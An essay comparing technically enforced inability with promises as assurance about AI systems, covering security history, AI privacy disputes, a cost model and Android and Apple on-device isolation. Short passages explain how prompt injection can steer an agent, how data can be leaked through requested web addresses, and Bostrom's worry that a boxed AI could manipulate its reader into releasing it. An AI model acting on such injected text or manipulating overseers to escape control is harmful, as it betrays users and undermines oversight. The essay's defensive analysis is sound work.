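# Architecturally enforced inability as a form of assurance about AI systems

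## Inability and promises: what is being compared

A company that runs an AI service can give customers two kinds of assurance that its staff will not read what they type. It can adopt a rule that administrators should not log in to the servers that handle customer requests, or it can build those servers without remote login software, so that even an administrator who wanted to log in remotely could not. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, draws this contrast between prohibiting the use of SSH, the standard program for operating a server remotely, and removing SSH from the server.

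A developer who does not want an AI model to delete files can train it not to, or can run it in a system that has no means of deleting anything. Architecturally enforced inability is the practice of building such limits into a system and giving outsiders evidence that they exist. It draws on half a century of computer security, and it matters for AI largely because the alternatives require so much trust from outsiders. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that researchers generally have no way to verify a cloud AI service's claim that it does not log certain user data.

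A *promise* is any assurance that depends on the will or policy of the party giving it, such as a contract, a privacy policy or a published commitment. A *disposition* is what training has made a model tend to do when it is able to choose. An *inability guarantee* is a claim that, under stated assumptions, a named party or program cannot do a named thing because the system gives it no way to do it.

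Promises and inability guarantees fail for different reasons. A promise fails when somebody changes their mind, makes a mistake or comes under pressure, whereas an inability guarantee fails when its mechanism breaks or one of its assumptions turns out to be false. The guarantee is not necessarily more reliable, since many companies keep their promises, a well-trained model may never do the harmful thing, and a bug can make a guarantee false from the start.

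### The four parts of an inability guarantee

No one can assess a company's claim that "we cannot read your data" until the company specifies who cannot do what, what mechanism prevents it, what assumptions this depends on, and what evidence an outsider can check.

For the server without remote login, the "who" is the staff who operate it, and the "what" is opening a command window on the running machine. The claim doesn't cover the engineers who write the next version of the software and could put the login back, or a technician who can physically open the machine.

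The mechanism also has to do more than leave a program out, because an administrator who can install software can install SSH. The builder has to close that route too, for example by allowing the machine to run only approved programs. Security engineers look for a *boundary*, a point where the system blocks forbidden effects and data flows. Every effect and data flow must pass through that point, because any way around it would remove the guarantee.

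The assumptions concern all the hardware, software and human effort that must work as stated for the guarantee to hold. Together these are called the *trusted computing base*, where "trusted" means only that the guarantee depends on them, whether or not they deserve the trust. Mortensen uses Apple's servers to show how much even a careful design can depend on. Apple controls the supply chain for its servers and checks the machines when they arrive at its data centres. But each machine needs its own secret identifying material. Mortensen gives two hypothetical failures that would make the evidence about the machines worthless. The factory could generate that material carelessly, or it could give every machine the same trivial value.

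Evidence that a stranger can check usually depends on cryptography, of which a little goes a long way:

- A *hash* is a short string of characters that a standard calculation produces from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and with a sound method nobody can in practice construct a second file that has the same hash. It therefore works as a fingerprint for a piece of software.
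- An *encryption key* is a secret value that controls how a program scrambles data and unscrambles it again. Many systems use keys in pairs. Anyone can scramble a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.
- A *digital signature* also uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature for a document, and anyone with the public key can confirm that this key signed exactly this document.

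With these tools, a server can send a signed hash of the software it has loaded, and a customer's device can compare it with the hashes of software that experts have examined. Without evidence of this kind, an inability guarantee is, to everyone outside the company, a promise that the company built the server without a login.

### Skills, paths to effects and paths to data

People use "cannot" of AI systems in three senses, and the evidence for one is often useless for another.

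Sometimes a model cannot do something, such as break into a bank's computers, because it lacks the skill. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model lacks the skill for offensive hacking, with tests of the model as evidence. Developers may also try to remove a skill that a model already has. Claims about skill quickly become outdated. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them beforehand, and that further training, or new software and tools around the model, can change what it can do.

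In other cases the model has the skill but no path to the effect. This kind of inability matters most for *agents*, which are models that act through tools such as file access, web requests or payments. A model by itself only produces output, usually text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names a function and supplies the details, and ordinary software outside the model carries it out. The boundary can be enforced between the request and the action. Suppose an agent reads an email containing the words "forward this mailbox to the following address" and wrongly follows them. This is *prompt injection*, in which a model mistakes text in a document or web page for an instruction. If the system has no function for sending anything out, the attempt fails, however thoroughly the email has misled the model. The guarantee has to cover effects, though, and not just the names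 of tools, because an agent with no email function but free use of the web can leak the mailbox by writing its contents into the address of a page it requests.

In the remaining sense, the provider (the company that runs the model) has no path to the customer's data, regardless of what the model can do. The party being restricted also owns the machine, writes its software and decides when to update it. A business that limits its own agent wants the limit to hold and can inspect it. A provider that says it cannot read prompts has to convince people who doubt it, so its claim depends almost entirely on evidence that outsiders can check. Neither kind of limit implies the other, since a server that hides every prompt from its owner can still run an agent that is able to empty a bank account.

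### Why a trained refusal is not an inability

Lee and colleagues give the fullest recent classification of such claims. They reviewed 112 studies and derived types of claim, argument and evidence for *safety cases*, which are documented arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. One family of claims, which they call capability-limited, is that a system is safe because of what it cannot do. They divide this family into control-based claims, which depend on design choices around the model, and intrinsic claims, which depend on properties of the model. The table compares their types with the senses of inability above.

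| Claim type in Lee and colleagues | Content of the claim | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Actuation-limited (control-based) | The system cannot send commands directly to industrial equipment | No path to the effect |
| Access-limited (control-based) | The system cannot connect to outside databases or the internet | No path to the effect |
| Tool-use limited (control-based) | The system can run only approved tools in an isolated environment | No path to any effect that the approved tools cannot produce |
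| Modality-limited (control-based) | The system handles text only, not images, audio or video | Missing skill or missing path, depending on the build |
| Knowledge-limited (intrinsic) | The system cannot retrieve or deduce anything outside an approved body of knowledge | Missing path for retrieving, missing skill for deducing |
| Goal-limited (intrinsic) | The system cannot start tasks without a human instruction | Missing path if outside software starts every task, otherwise a disposition |
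| Trained refusal (intrinsic) | The model declines unsafe requests because of its training | A disposition |

The last row departs from the paper. Lee and colleagues place refusal among the intrinsic claims, where the model's internal properties make unsafe actions "inherently infeasible". They usefully count the claim as control-based if a filter or other software outside the model does the refusing, but this still groups trained refusal with missing skill, which is quite different. A developer trains a model to refuse to explain how to make a weapon because the model could otherwise explain it. The model has both the skill and the path, since the explanation would only be more text. Only its tendency to decline prevents it from answering, and that tendency has to hold for every wording of every request, whereas a missing internet connection does not depend on the wording. The paper notes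 that a model's behaviour varies with its prompts, and that some failures, including role-play that exploits the model, emerge only in tests resembling real deployment.

The paper's choice has some merit. Its categories are meant to overlap, and for someone deciding whether to deploy a system, a refusal that no input could defeat would be as good as a missing skill. But it is hard to show that no input could defeat it. Lee and colleagues expect capability-limited claims to rest on inspection of the mechanism or on adversarial testing. An engineer can inspect whether a system has a network connection, but the main evidence that a refusal will hold is that people have tried to break it and failed.

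Tests for a missing skill are open to an old objection. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the United States Air Force, discussed "tiger teams", groups that test a computer system by trying to break into it. Anderson knew of no tiger team that had failed. A successful break-in reveals a flaw, but a failed attempt leaves the security of the system unknown, because the team may not have been good enough.

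Moving the refusal into a filter outside the model helps only if the filter applies a rule that requires no judgement. A filter that drops all outgoing network traffic meets this condition, but one that estimates whether a passage of text is dangerous will let through whatever it wrongly judges safe. Lee and colleagues would count both as control-based.

### Where the ideas come from

Anderson's problem somewhat resembled the one that agents pose. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Keeping outsiders out would not help, because the study assumed a malicious user who already had a legitimate account. The proposed solution was the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program tries to use another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the user running the program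 may do. The list can be a grid, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use across the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking. It must be tamper-proof. The system must always invoke it, for every program. It must also be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness can be assured. The companion volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), equates this third requirement with being capable of proof.

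A Honeywell system of the day did not meet the requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which resembles a reference monitor. But programs called on the operating system for tasks such as reading and writing files, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

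The study weighed two improvements. One was a new operating system built around a small core that held all the security functions. The other was to give each user a *virtual machine*, a software imitation of a whole computer, so that several users could share the hardware while each seemed to have a separate computer. The second volume warned that virtual machines might restrict sharing too much for some uses. It also cautioned that a narrow interface reduces the means of attack but doesn't eliminate them, since a user who can send queries but not write programs can still probe for flaws with nonsensical input. The reference monitor also depended on other conditions: the system had to know who its users were, guards and locks had to protect the equipment, and the hardware had to work.

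Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gave eight design principles for this kind of protection. The best known is *least privilege*, under which every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and reduces the number of programs to audit for possible misuse. Another principle is to deny access by default and grant it explicitly, so that mistakes tend to block legitimate access, which users notice, rather than allow improper access, which they may miss. The paper also defines confinement, a problem Butler Lampson had posed in 1973, as letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it.

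Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that preventing every unauthorised use is a negative requirement. To prove that a system meets it, one must show that one has anticipated every possible threat. They warned that concentrating on mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can produce false confidence in the system as a whole. They also noted that "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" could supply some of the protection instead of the computer.

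Chemical engineers arrived at a similar idea, called inherently safer design. The National Academies' *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) credits Trevor Kletz of the chemical company ICI with first setting it out in 1978. Kletz wrote in *Inherently Safer Plants* that engineers usually identified a plant's hazards and then added equipment to control them. He wanted them to avoid the hazards instead, by using less of a dangerous material, using it in a milder form, replacing it with a safer one, or eliminating the dangerous step. He summarised the principle as "What you don't have, can't leak". The chemical that leaked at Bhopal was convenient but not essential to store, and many companies cut their stocks drastically after the leak.

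Kletz's example of fire protection applies well to computers. A water spray is an active measure because someone or something has to turn it on, and its valves may stick. Fire insulation is passive, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that does not burn removes the possibility of fire. A model trained to refuse resembles the spray, since it has to respond correctly each time. A login that the company has disabled but left installed resembles the insulation. A server without the login software is closest to the material that does not burn, though its protection is a little weaker because software is far easier to put back. Chemical hazards also have no equivalent of Anderson's malicious user, who searches for a way around the design. Even for chemical plants, Kletz denied that inherently safer design guaranteed absolute safety.

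The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the distinction into the debate about advanced AI with his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided methods for controlling a very capable AI into *capability control*, which limits what the system can do, and *motivation selection*, which EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* defines as influencing what the AI wants to do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists the main forms of capability control, including boxing (cutting the system off from the outside world), stunting (limiting its speed, memory or information), tripwires that shut it down when it crosses a set limit, and incentives.

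Incentives fit the category badly, for much the same reason that refusal fits badly among inabilities. In one of Bostrom's schemes, the AI values certain secret codes most, and its keepers hand them over one at a time for good behaviour. Such a system could misbehave at any moment, but it calculates that doing so would not be in its interest. A 2014 account of the chapter, published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, remarks that this seems to overlap with motivation selection, and under the definitions given earlier it is a disposition.

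Boxing is the closest of Bostrom's methods to an inability guarantee, and he had doubts about it. A physical box can have openings that nobody thought of. For example, a computer might produce radio signals by moving electrons in its circuits, so the box would need radio shielding. Limiting the flow of information has a different weakness, because an AI has to interact with the world to be useful. Even a machine that could only type "yes" or "no" would affect the world through whoever read its answers. Bostrom worried that a clever enough system could manipulate that reader into letting it out, which makes the reader part of the trusted computing base.

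## How promises fail, and when a guarantee is worth its cost

A promise about data can fail even when everyone who made it was honest. Employees write a privacy policy at one point in time, but it has to hold for as long as the data exist, even if the law or the company's finances or staff change.

A court can override a company's privacy policy, and most companies reserve the right to comply if one does. The company can also change the policy itself. Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' chats by default, but in August 2025 it announced that it would start doing so unless users opted out. The data can also pass to a new owner. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' DNA data was among the assets for sale. The buyer, a non-profit led by one of the founders, promised to keep the existing privacy policy, but customers had not chosen that buyer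 and could have got a worse one.

Employees can break a promise their employer means to keep. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had let any employee or contractor watch customers' private videos, and that one employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women in their homes. Outsiders can also get access to private data. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The database held over a million log entries, some of them containing users' chats.

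A promise may also cover less than customers suppose, so a company could keep it to the letter and still train on something a customer believed was off limits. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a policy updated in March 2026, allows the company to train models on what individuals type into services such as ChatGPT unless they opt out, and opting out protects only new conversations. By default, OpenAI does not train on business customers' data. Under the help-centre version of the policy, which also covers the coding agent Codex, OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if a user who has opted out clicks "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" on an answer.

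All these failures, except the problem of wording, depend on the company having a readable copy of the data. If the company holds only encrypted data and has no key, a thief, a curious employee or a new owner gets nothing useful. This is the main advantage of replacing the promise with an inability guarantee.

### The New York Times order

The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, alleging that the company had trained models on Times articles without permission. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* defends such training as fair use. The Times and other news organisations wanted records of ChatGPT's answers, which they expected to contain infringing text.

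OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days of a user deleting it. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise have deleted. In a filing ten days later, OpenAI (2025) objected that preserving every user's conversations was unprecedented. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. For over four months, the order prevented OpenAI from keeping its promise to erase the chats that users deleted.

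The dispute then moved from keeping chats to handing them over. OpenAI had prepared a random sample of 20 million consumer chats, covering about two years, and removed names and other identifying details. In November Wang ordered it to give the whole sample to the news organisations. In a letter excerpted in Willison (2025), OpenAI protested that courts do not let people who sue Google search the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. Wang rejected the objection. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*, she found the existing privacy protections adequate and wondered why OpenAI had paid to de-identify the entire sample if it never meant to produce it. Stein upheld this order too, in January 2026. According to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, OpenAI said the plaintiffs can search the chats but cannot copy or print anything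 not directly relevant to the case.

The news organisations reasonably argued that they could hardly show what ChatGPT gives its users without records of its answers, which only OpenAI had. The court also took some care over privacy. But even with names removed, a chat that mentions somebody's job, town and illness may still identify them.

OpenAI said in June 2025 that the preservation order did not affect businesses using its "zero data retention" service, because it never stored their prompts or the answers. These customers still had to take OpenAI's word that it stored nothing, but if a company really does not keep data, there is nothing for a court to preserve.

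A technical limit can still be subject to court orders. The May order required OpenAI to change how its systems would behave in future, and a judge might likewise order a provider that keeps no logs to start keeping them. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would weaken the lock on an iPhone. Apple fought it, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled how far such orders can go. A provider that controls its own software updates remains exposed to such demands.

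### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026, a group of about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI solved one of the best-known problems in mathematics. They proved that under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, a fluid that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents ran on an unreleased model that had been in training since 28 August. They started work on 1 September and had the proof about 88 hours later.

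The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems for almost a year, and had solved a version for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Buckmaster said in a public statement that they had put all their drafts into OpenAI's Codex throughout the project. According to his account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

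OpenAI gave a partial assurance in its announcement. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before the pair published it, and that nobody had accessed any specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it could not rule out the unlikely possibility that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models.

The following evening OpenAI went much further. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the company's statement to the New York Times that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could possibly have affected the system, through training or otherwise. That period includes 15 August, when the pair made their breakthrough, so the denial covers what was probably the most valuable material, but not the drafts from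 earlier in the project or anything Alpöge typed. The denial is also a claim of inability. It specifies whose data could not have affected what, but the sentence the magazine quotes gives no mechanism that prevented it, no assumptions and nothing an outsider could check.

There are good reasons to think OpenAI did nothing wrong. Both teams built on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, and this could account for similarities between the proofs. OpenAI's result on the Euler equations also differs from the pair's in that it doesn't allow an outside force to act on the fluid. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on computers without live web access. Buckmaster himself wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI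 had used the data and was not accusing anyone.

On the other side, OpenAI had a motive. It started the project after hearing rumours that two of the major problems had been solved, and spent millions of dollars on it. In *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, Mills (2026) asks whether AI laboratories now compete with their own customers. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also followed an approach similar to the pair's, although the two Euler proofs were different, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

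Another mathematician, Andreas Thom of TU Dresden, had already asked OpenAI the same question. He had spent months discussing his research with ChatGPT before OpenAI announced, on 1 August, a result that used the approach he had been taking. He asked whether his chats had entered the training data, and whether the system could access them while it worked on the proof. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied in one line that this had not happened. After reading the Navier–Stokes announcement, Thom called the reply unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. He had switched off training in his settings on 29 June, but that did not cover his earlier chats, and he could not check whether the setting worked. He does not claim to have proof that his chats were used, and has asked OpenAI to disclose the basis for its denial.

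### What evidence could have settled it

The drafts could have reached the proof in several ways, and each would leave different evidence. OpenAI's staff might have put ideas from the drafts into their instructions to the agents. The instructions would show this, and OpenAI offered to let the pair see all of them. The agents might instead have looked up the drafts while they worked. A complete log of the files and pages they opened would settle that, provided the agents could not get around the system that recorded it. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists the release of the agents' logs among the facts that could resolve the dispute.

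Training is much harder to check. An investigator would start with the accounts. If the pair had used a business plan, or had opted out from the start and never clicked a feedback button, OpenAI's rules would have excluded their drafts, but the company would still need records showing that its software had followed those rules. If the drafts were eligible, somebody would have to look for them in the training data, which is difficult partly because of a privacy measure. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* describes disconnecting conversations from accounts before using them, after which the company may be unable to find a person's data by searching for that person.

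The mathematics would still be there, however, so an independent auditor with the pair's drafts could search the training data for distinctive formulas and sentences. A match would prove that the drafts were in the data, but not that they had made any difference. Finding no match would be reassuring but inconclusive, since developers also train models on text that other models have rewritten. To measure the drafts' influence directly, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and see whether the agents still found the proof. That would be very expensive, and a single failure could be due to chance.

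Outsiders can test some models without seeing the training data by checking whether a model recognises original passages more reliably than paraphrases. But this gives only statistical evidence and requires access to the model, which OpenAI had not released. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argued in *A Modest Proposal* that people should ask exactly how OpenAI got its result, and wanted the company to document its agents, training data, prompts and dates. Popular AI (2026) notes in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* that there is no evidence the private work was used to train the model, but that outsiders also have no good way to trace where a closed model's ideas came from.

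OpenAI may therefore be innocent and still unable to prove it. An inability guarantee would have helped OpenAI as well as its customers. If Codex had processed the drafts in a form that OpenAI could not read, and outsiders could have verified this, the company would have had a convincing answer to both of Buckmaster's questions. The guarantee would not have prevented the race, since OpenAI says that a rumour was enough to start the project.

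### Where the law already prefers technical measures

European regulators have had to decide when a promise is not enough to protect data that leaves the European Union. In July 2020, in a case known as *Schrems II*, the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. Companies could still use standard contracts in which the recipient promises to protect the data. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it cannot stop a foreign intelligence agency from demanding the data. Companies therefore now had to check whether the law of the recipient's country would undermine the contract, and add further protection if it would.

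The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, described possible further protections in its Recommendations 01/2020, finalised in June 2021. It advised that contracts and internal rules alone will generally not prevent foreign authorities from accessing data, and that in some situations only technical measures can.

In one of the Board's examples, a European company encrypts a backup before storing it abroad and keeps the keys in Europe or in another country with adequate protection. The Board considered this effective, provided that the encryption can withstand the foreign authorities and is implemented without mistakes. In another example, a company sends data to a cloud provider that has to read them unencrypted to do its work, in a country whose authorities have excessive powers. The Board could not think of any effective technical measure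 for this case. Encrypting the data on the way to the provider and on its disks does not help if the provider also holds the keys. The Board did not rule out that technology might one day solve the problem.

An ordinary AI service resembles the second example, since a model must process readable text to produce an answer. Confidential computing is an attempt to supply the missing measure by confining the readable text to hardware designed so that the provider cannot open it. It might still fall short of the Board's standard if the same government could pressure both the cloud provider and the chipmaker.

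In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States under standard contracts, after finding that Meta's additional measures did not make up for the weaknesses of American law. Two years later it fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because employees in China could read European users' data remotely and TikTok had not shown that the data were adequately protected there. During the inquiry, TikTok had assured the regulator that it did not store this data on servers in China, but it later discovered that some was stored there and had to correct its evidence.

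For data sent to the United States, Europe has largely gone back to relying on promises. A 2022 American executive order limited surveillance and created a way for Europeans to complain, though a later president could revoke it. In July 2023 the European Commission accepted these protections as adequate, and companies that join the resulting Data Privacy Framework can receive European data without additional technical measures. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025, and the French politician who challenged it has appealed. European law therefore requires technical measures when regulators do not trust the foreign government, not as a general rule, and a new political agreement can remove the requirement without any change in the technology.

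### Working out when a guarantee pays

A customer choosing between a promise and a guarantee can start with a calculation. Let *L* be the loss if the protection fails, *p* the chance that the promise fails in a given year, and *q* the chance that the boundary fails in that year. Let *c* be the extra yearly cost of the guarantee, whether from special hardware, slower service or lost features.

With the promise, the average loss per year is *pL*. With the guarantee it is *qL*, plus the certain cost *c*. The guarantee is cheaper if *qL* + *c* is less than *pL*, which is the same as

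(*p* − *q*)*L* > *c*.

The amount on the left is the loss the boundary prevents in an average year. The table uses invented numbers: a 2% yearly chance that the promise fails, a 0.5% yearly chance that the boundary fails, and an extra cost of $50,000 a year.

| Loss if protection fails | Average yearly cost of the promise | Average yearly cost of the guarantee | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
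| $2 million | $40,000 | $10,000 + $50,000 = $60,000 | Promise |
| $5 million | $100,000 | $25,000 + $50,000 = $75,000 | Guarantee |

The promise and the guarantee cost the same when a failure would cause a loss of about $3.3 million. So a hospital with many patient records might buy the guarantee, while a restaurant using the same service to write menus should not, even though both face the same chances of failure.

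Small yearly chances also add up. If the years are independent, the chance that the promise fails at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. For the boundary it is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. This matters for data that stays sensitive for a long time, such as a genome. But a company can reduce the risk under either arrangement by deleting the data early.

### What the calculation leaves out

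An average loss doesn't show whether failures happen separately or all at once. Suppose that 1,000 customers each stand to lose $5 million and each face a 0.5% yearly chance that the boundary fails. If their failures are independent, about five of them lose their data in a typical year, which costs $25 million. If they all rely on the same chip design and the only danger is a flaw in it, nothing happens in 199 years out of 200, and in the remaining year all 1,000 lose their data, which costs $5 billion. The average yearly loss is the same in both cases, but a provider or insurer that could easily pay five customers might go bankrupt if it owed money to 1,000, so the customers in the second case may never be compensated.

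Promises can also fail for everyone at once, as they did for ordinary ChatGPT users under the New York Times order. But a flaw in a chip can affect the customers of many competing providers together, so a customer who splits data between two of them may gain less safety than expected.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows *p* and *q* very accurately. Published breaches are a poor guide to *p* because many misuses of data never come to light. *q* depends on flaws that nobody has found yet, and private inference providers had incidents in November 2026. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, if a system has run for *n* years without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that its yearly chance of failure is below about 3/*n*. Showing that *q* is below 0.5% would therefore take about 600 years of clean operation. A provider could add up the years run by many machines, but machines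 with the same design share the same flaws, so they do not count as separate tests.

Errors of this size can reverse the decision. If the true value of *q* in the example were 1.5% instead of 0.5%, the boundary would prevent only $25,000 of losses a year for the customer with $5 million at stake, and it would no longer be worth $50,000. The chances also change over time. After a researcher publishes an attack on a chip, *q* can rise sharply overnight and stay high until the manufacturer releases a fix. Thieves also put more effort into stealing valuable data, so *p* and *q* may both be higher for the customers with the most to lose.

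A heavy enough contractual penalty can make *p* very small, but only if someone is likely to detect the breach. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider could gain $1 million by secretly training on a customer's data and would pay $10 million if caught. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected penalty is $2 million, which is more than the gain. If the chance falls to 5%, the expected penalty is only $500,000 and cheating is profitable. Customers have little hope of detecting training, as Buckmaster and Thom both found when they tried to learn whether it had happened. Penalties also have no effect on a court order and do little to stop a thief.

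The formula also adds up cost and loss as if one party bore both. Usually the provider pays to build the boundary, while the customer suffers the loss if data escape. A provider may therefore decline to build a boundary that would be worthwhile overall, unless customers will pay more for it or the law makes the provider liable for their losses. Even then, customers need evidence that the boundary exists, or a dishonest provider could charge the higher price and build nothing.

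### When a promise is the better choice

Some rules cannot be turned into a boundary because applying them takes judgement. A company might promise to use customers' data only in ways those customers would reasonably expect. Software cannot reliably enforce this promise, because what is reasonable depends on the customer and the circumstances. An engineer could replace it with a cruder rule, such as blocking all use of the data outside the service, but that would also prevent uses that customers would welcome. If the promise is in a contract, the parties can argue about a doubtful case and a court can decide it. For an AI agent, the equivalent is training the model to use judgement, although trained behaviour fails in its own ways.

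Promises are also better when there are good reasons to make exceptions. If a customer loses their key to an encrypted archive, the provider can help only if it has its own access to the archive. That access also lets it investigate faults and suspected misuse. A provider can build exceptions into a boundary, for instance by requiring two people to approve each access, but every exception is another way through. If the exceptions are frequent and hard to predict, the provider has an expensive boundary that it opens every day, and customers are again relying on the judgement of its staff.

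Finally, a promise is often enough when the harm would be small, easy to notice and easy to undo. If an agent that orders office supplies buys the wrong paper, somebody sees the delivery and sends it back. The customer can complain to the agent's vendor or switch to another, and the vendor knows this, so its promise has some force even without a lawsuit. If medical records leak, by contrast, the patients may not find out for years, and nobody can make the people who have read the records forget them.

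## Keeping data on the user's device

If a model runs on the customer's phone or laptop and the prompt stays there, the provider has no copy to train on, hand to a court or lose in a breach. Apple calls on-device processing the cornerstone of its approach to privacy, and points out that data which exists only on users' devices is by definition spread out. An attacker would have to break into each device separately to get the chats that a single breach of a provider's database may expose.

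Running the model on the phone doesn't by itself keep the prompt there. A phone runs many programs, most of which can use the internet, so the operating system has to stop the prompt from reaching them.

### Following one message

Smart Reply is an Android feature that suggests answers to messages, such as a friend's request for your address. Google's paper *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) explains how the feature works.

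1. The messaging app displays the message, and Android passes the text on the screen to Android System Intelligence, a package of features written by Google.
2. Android System Intelligence works out some possible replies. It keeps the text in memory for a short time and then discards it.
3. The suggestions appear at the keyboard, but Android System Intelligence draws them itself, in an area that the keyboard program cannot read.
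4. The user taps a suggestion, and only then does its text leave the protected area.

The third step leaked a little information, because the keyboard can detect how many suggestions are on display. If the list shrank with every letter typed, a malicious keyboard could gradually infer the text of the suggestions. Smart Reply therefore stops narrowing the list after a few keystrokes.

Google has since moved such features to Gemini Nano, its small language model for phones. Without this isolation, a keyboard would need direct access to the conversation to suggest replies (Google, 2024).

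For the message to stay on the phone, several things must be true:

- The process that runs the model has no network connection, and cannot pass the text to another program that has one.
- Nothing uploads the model's answers, since a suggested reply can give away the message it responds to.
- Logs and crash reports leave the text out. A crash report may include a copy of part of a program's memory, and the prompt could be in it.
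- The feature does not send difficult requests to a server.

Even then, the guarantee ends when the user sends the reply, which travels through the messaging service like any other message.

### How Android closes the paths

Google built the Private Compute Core, a protected environment inside Android, to meet these conditions. (It is unrelated to Apple's Private Cloud Compute.) Android apps normally need the INTERNET permission to use the internet, and the features in the Private Compute Core have not had it since Android 12. They could still pass the text to another app that has the permission, so Android also lets them exchange data only with packages on a list. In 2022 the list for Android System Intelligence had seven entries, including the packages for contacts, telephony and Bluetooth.

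Keeping data on the user's device is a version of Lampson's confinement problem. Android System Intelligence has permission to read text messages and call logs, and to use the camera, microphone and location. Google considers such permissions generally safe to grant because the package has so few ways to pass on the data it collects.

The only remaining connection to the internet is through a separate open-source program called Private Compute Services. It can download general-purpose models, and it can fetch an item from a server's database without revealing which one. It also supports *federated learning*, in which each phone uses its own data to calculate an improvement to a shared model and sends back only the result.

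A method called secure aggregation hides each phone's result from the server. In a simplified version, two phones have the numbers 3 and 5 to report. They share a random number, say 40. One phone adds it and sends 43, while the other subtracts it and sends −35. The server adds these and gets 8, the correct total, but it can't work out either phone's number. In practice, each total covers many phones, often thousands.

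So some information derived from users' data can leave the phone. The guarantee is only that Google cannot see any one person's contribution.

Google says that AICore, the part of Android that runs Gemini Nano for apps, has no direct internet access and that only a full operating system update can change the list of packages it may communicate with. Google also says that AICore keeps no record of prompts or answers. But these limits don't apply to the app that calls AICore. A note-taking app that asks for a summary already has the notes, and if it has internet access, it can upload them along with the summary.

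Outsiders can check much of this. Anyone can list the permissions a package requests, inspect a running phone with Android's standard debugging tool, and read the source code of Private Compute Services. Outsiders can't read the source code of Android System Intelligence, which Google keeps closed. This is acceptable for most purposes because the boundary lies outside the closed code. An important exception is the usage statistics that phones contribute to the totals, because closed code enforces Google's published policy on what they may include. Also, the published source is evidence about a particular phone only if that phone runs programs built from it.

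Google can update the closed features separately from the rest of Android, and the new versions remain inside the same boundary. An operating system update can change the boundary, and therefore the guarantee, for example by giving the model's process a network connection. Outsiders could see the new permission, but only if they looked for it.

### Apple's devices

On Apple's devices, the same feature may run locally or in the cloud. Apple says a model on the device determines whether the device can handle a task. If it can't, the device sends the relevant data to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's cloud service designed so that Apple cannot read the requests. Proofreading an email might happen in either place, so users cannot tell from the task whether their text has left the device.

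Apple lets users switch on a report and export a file that lists the requests their device has sent to Private Cloud Compute or to optional extensions. The file is useful evidence, but it comes from Apple's own software and covers only those destinations.

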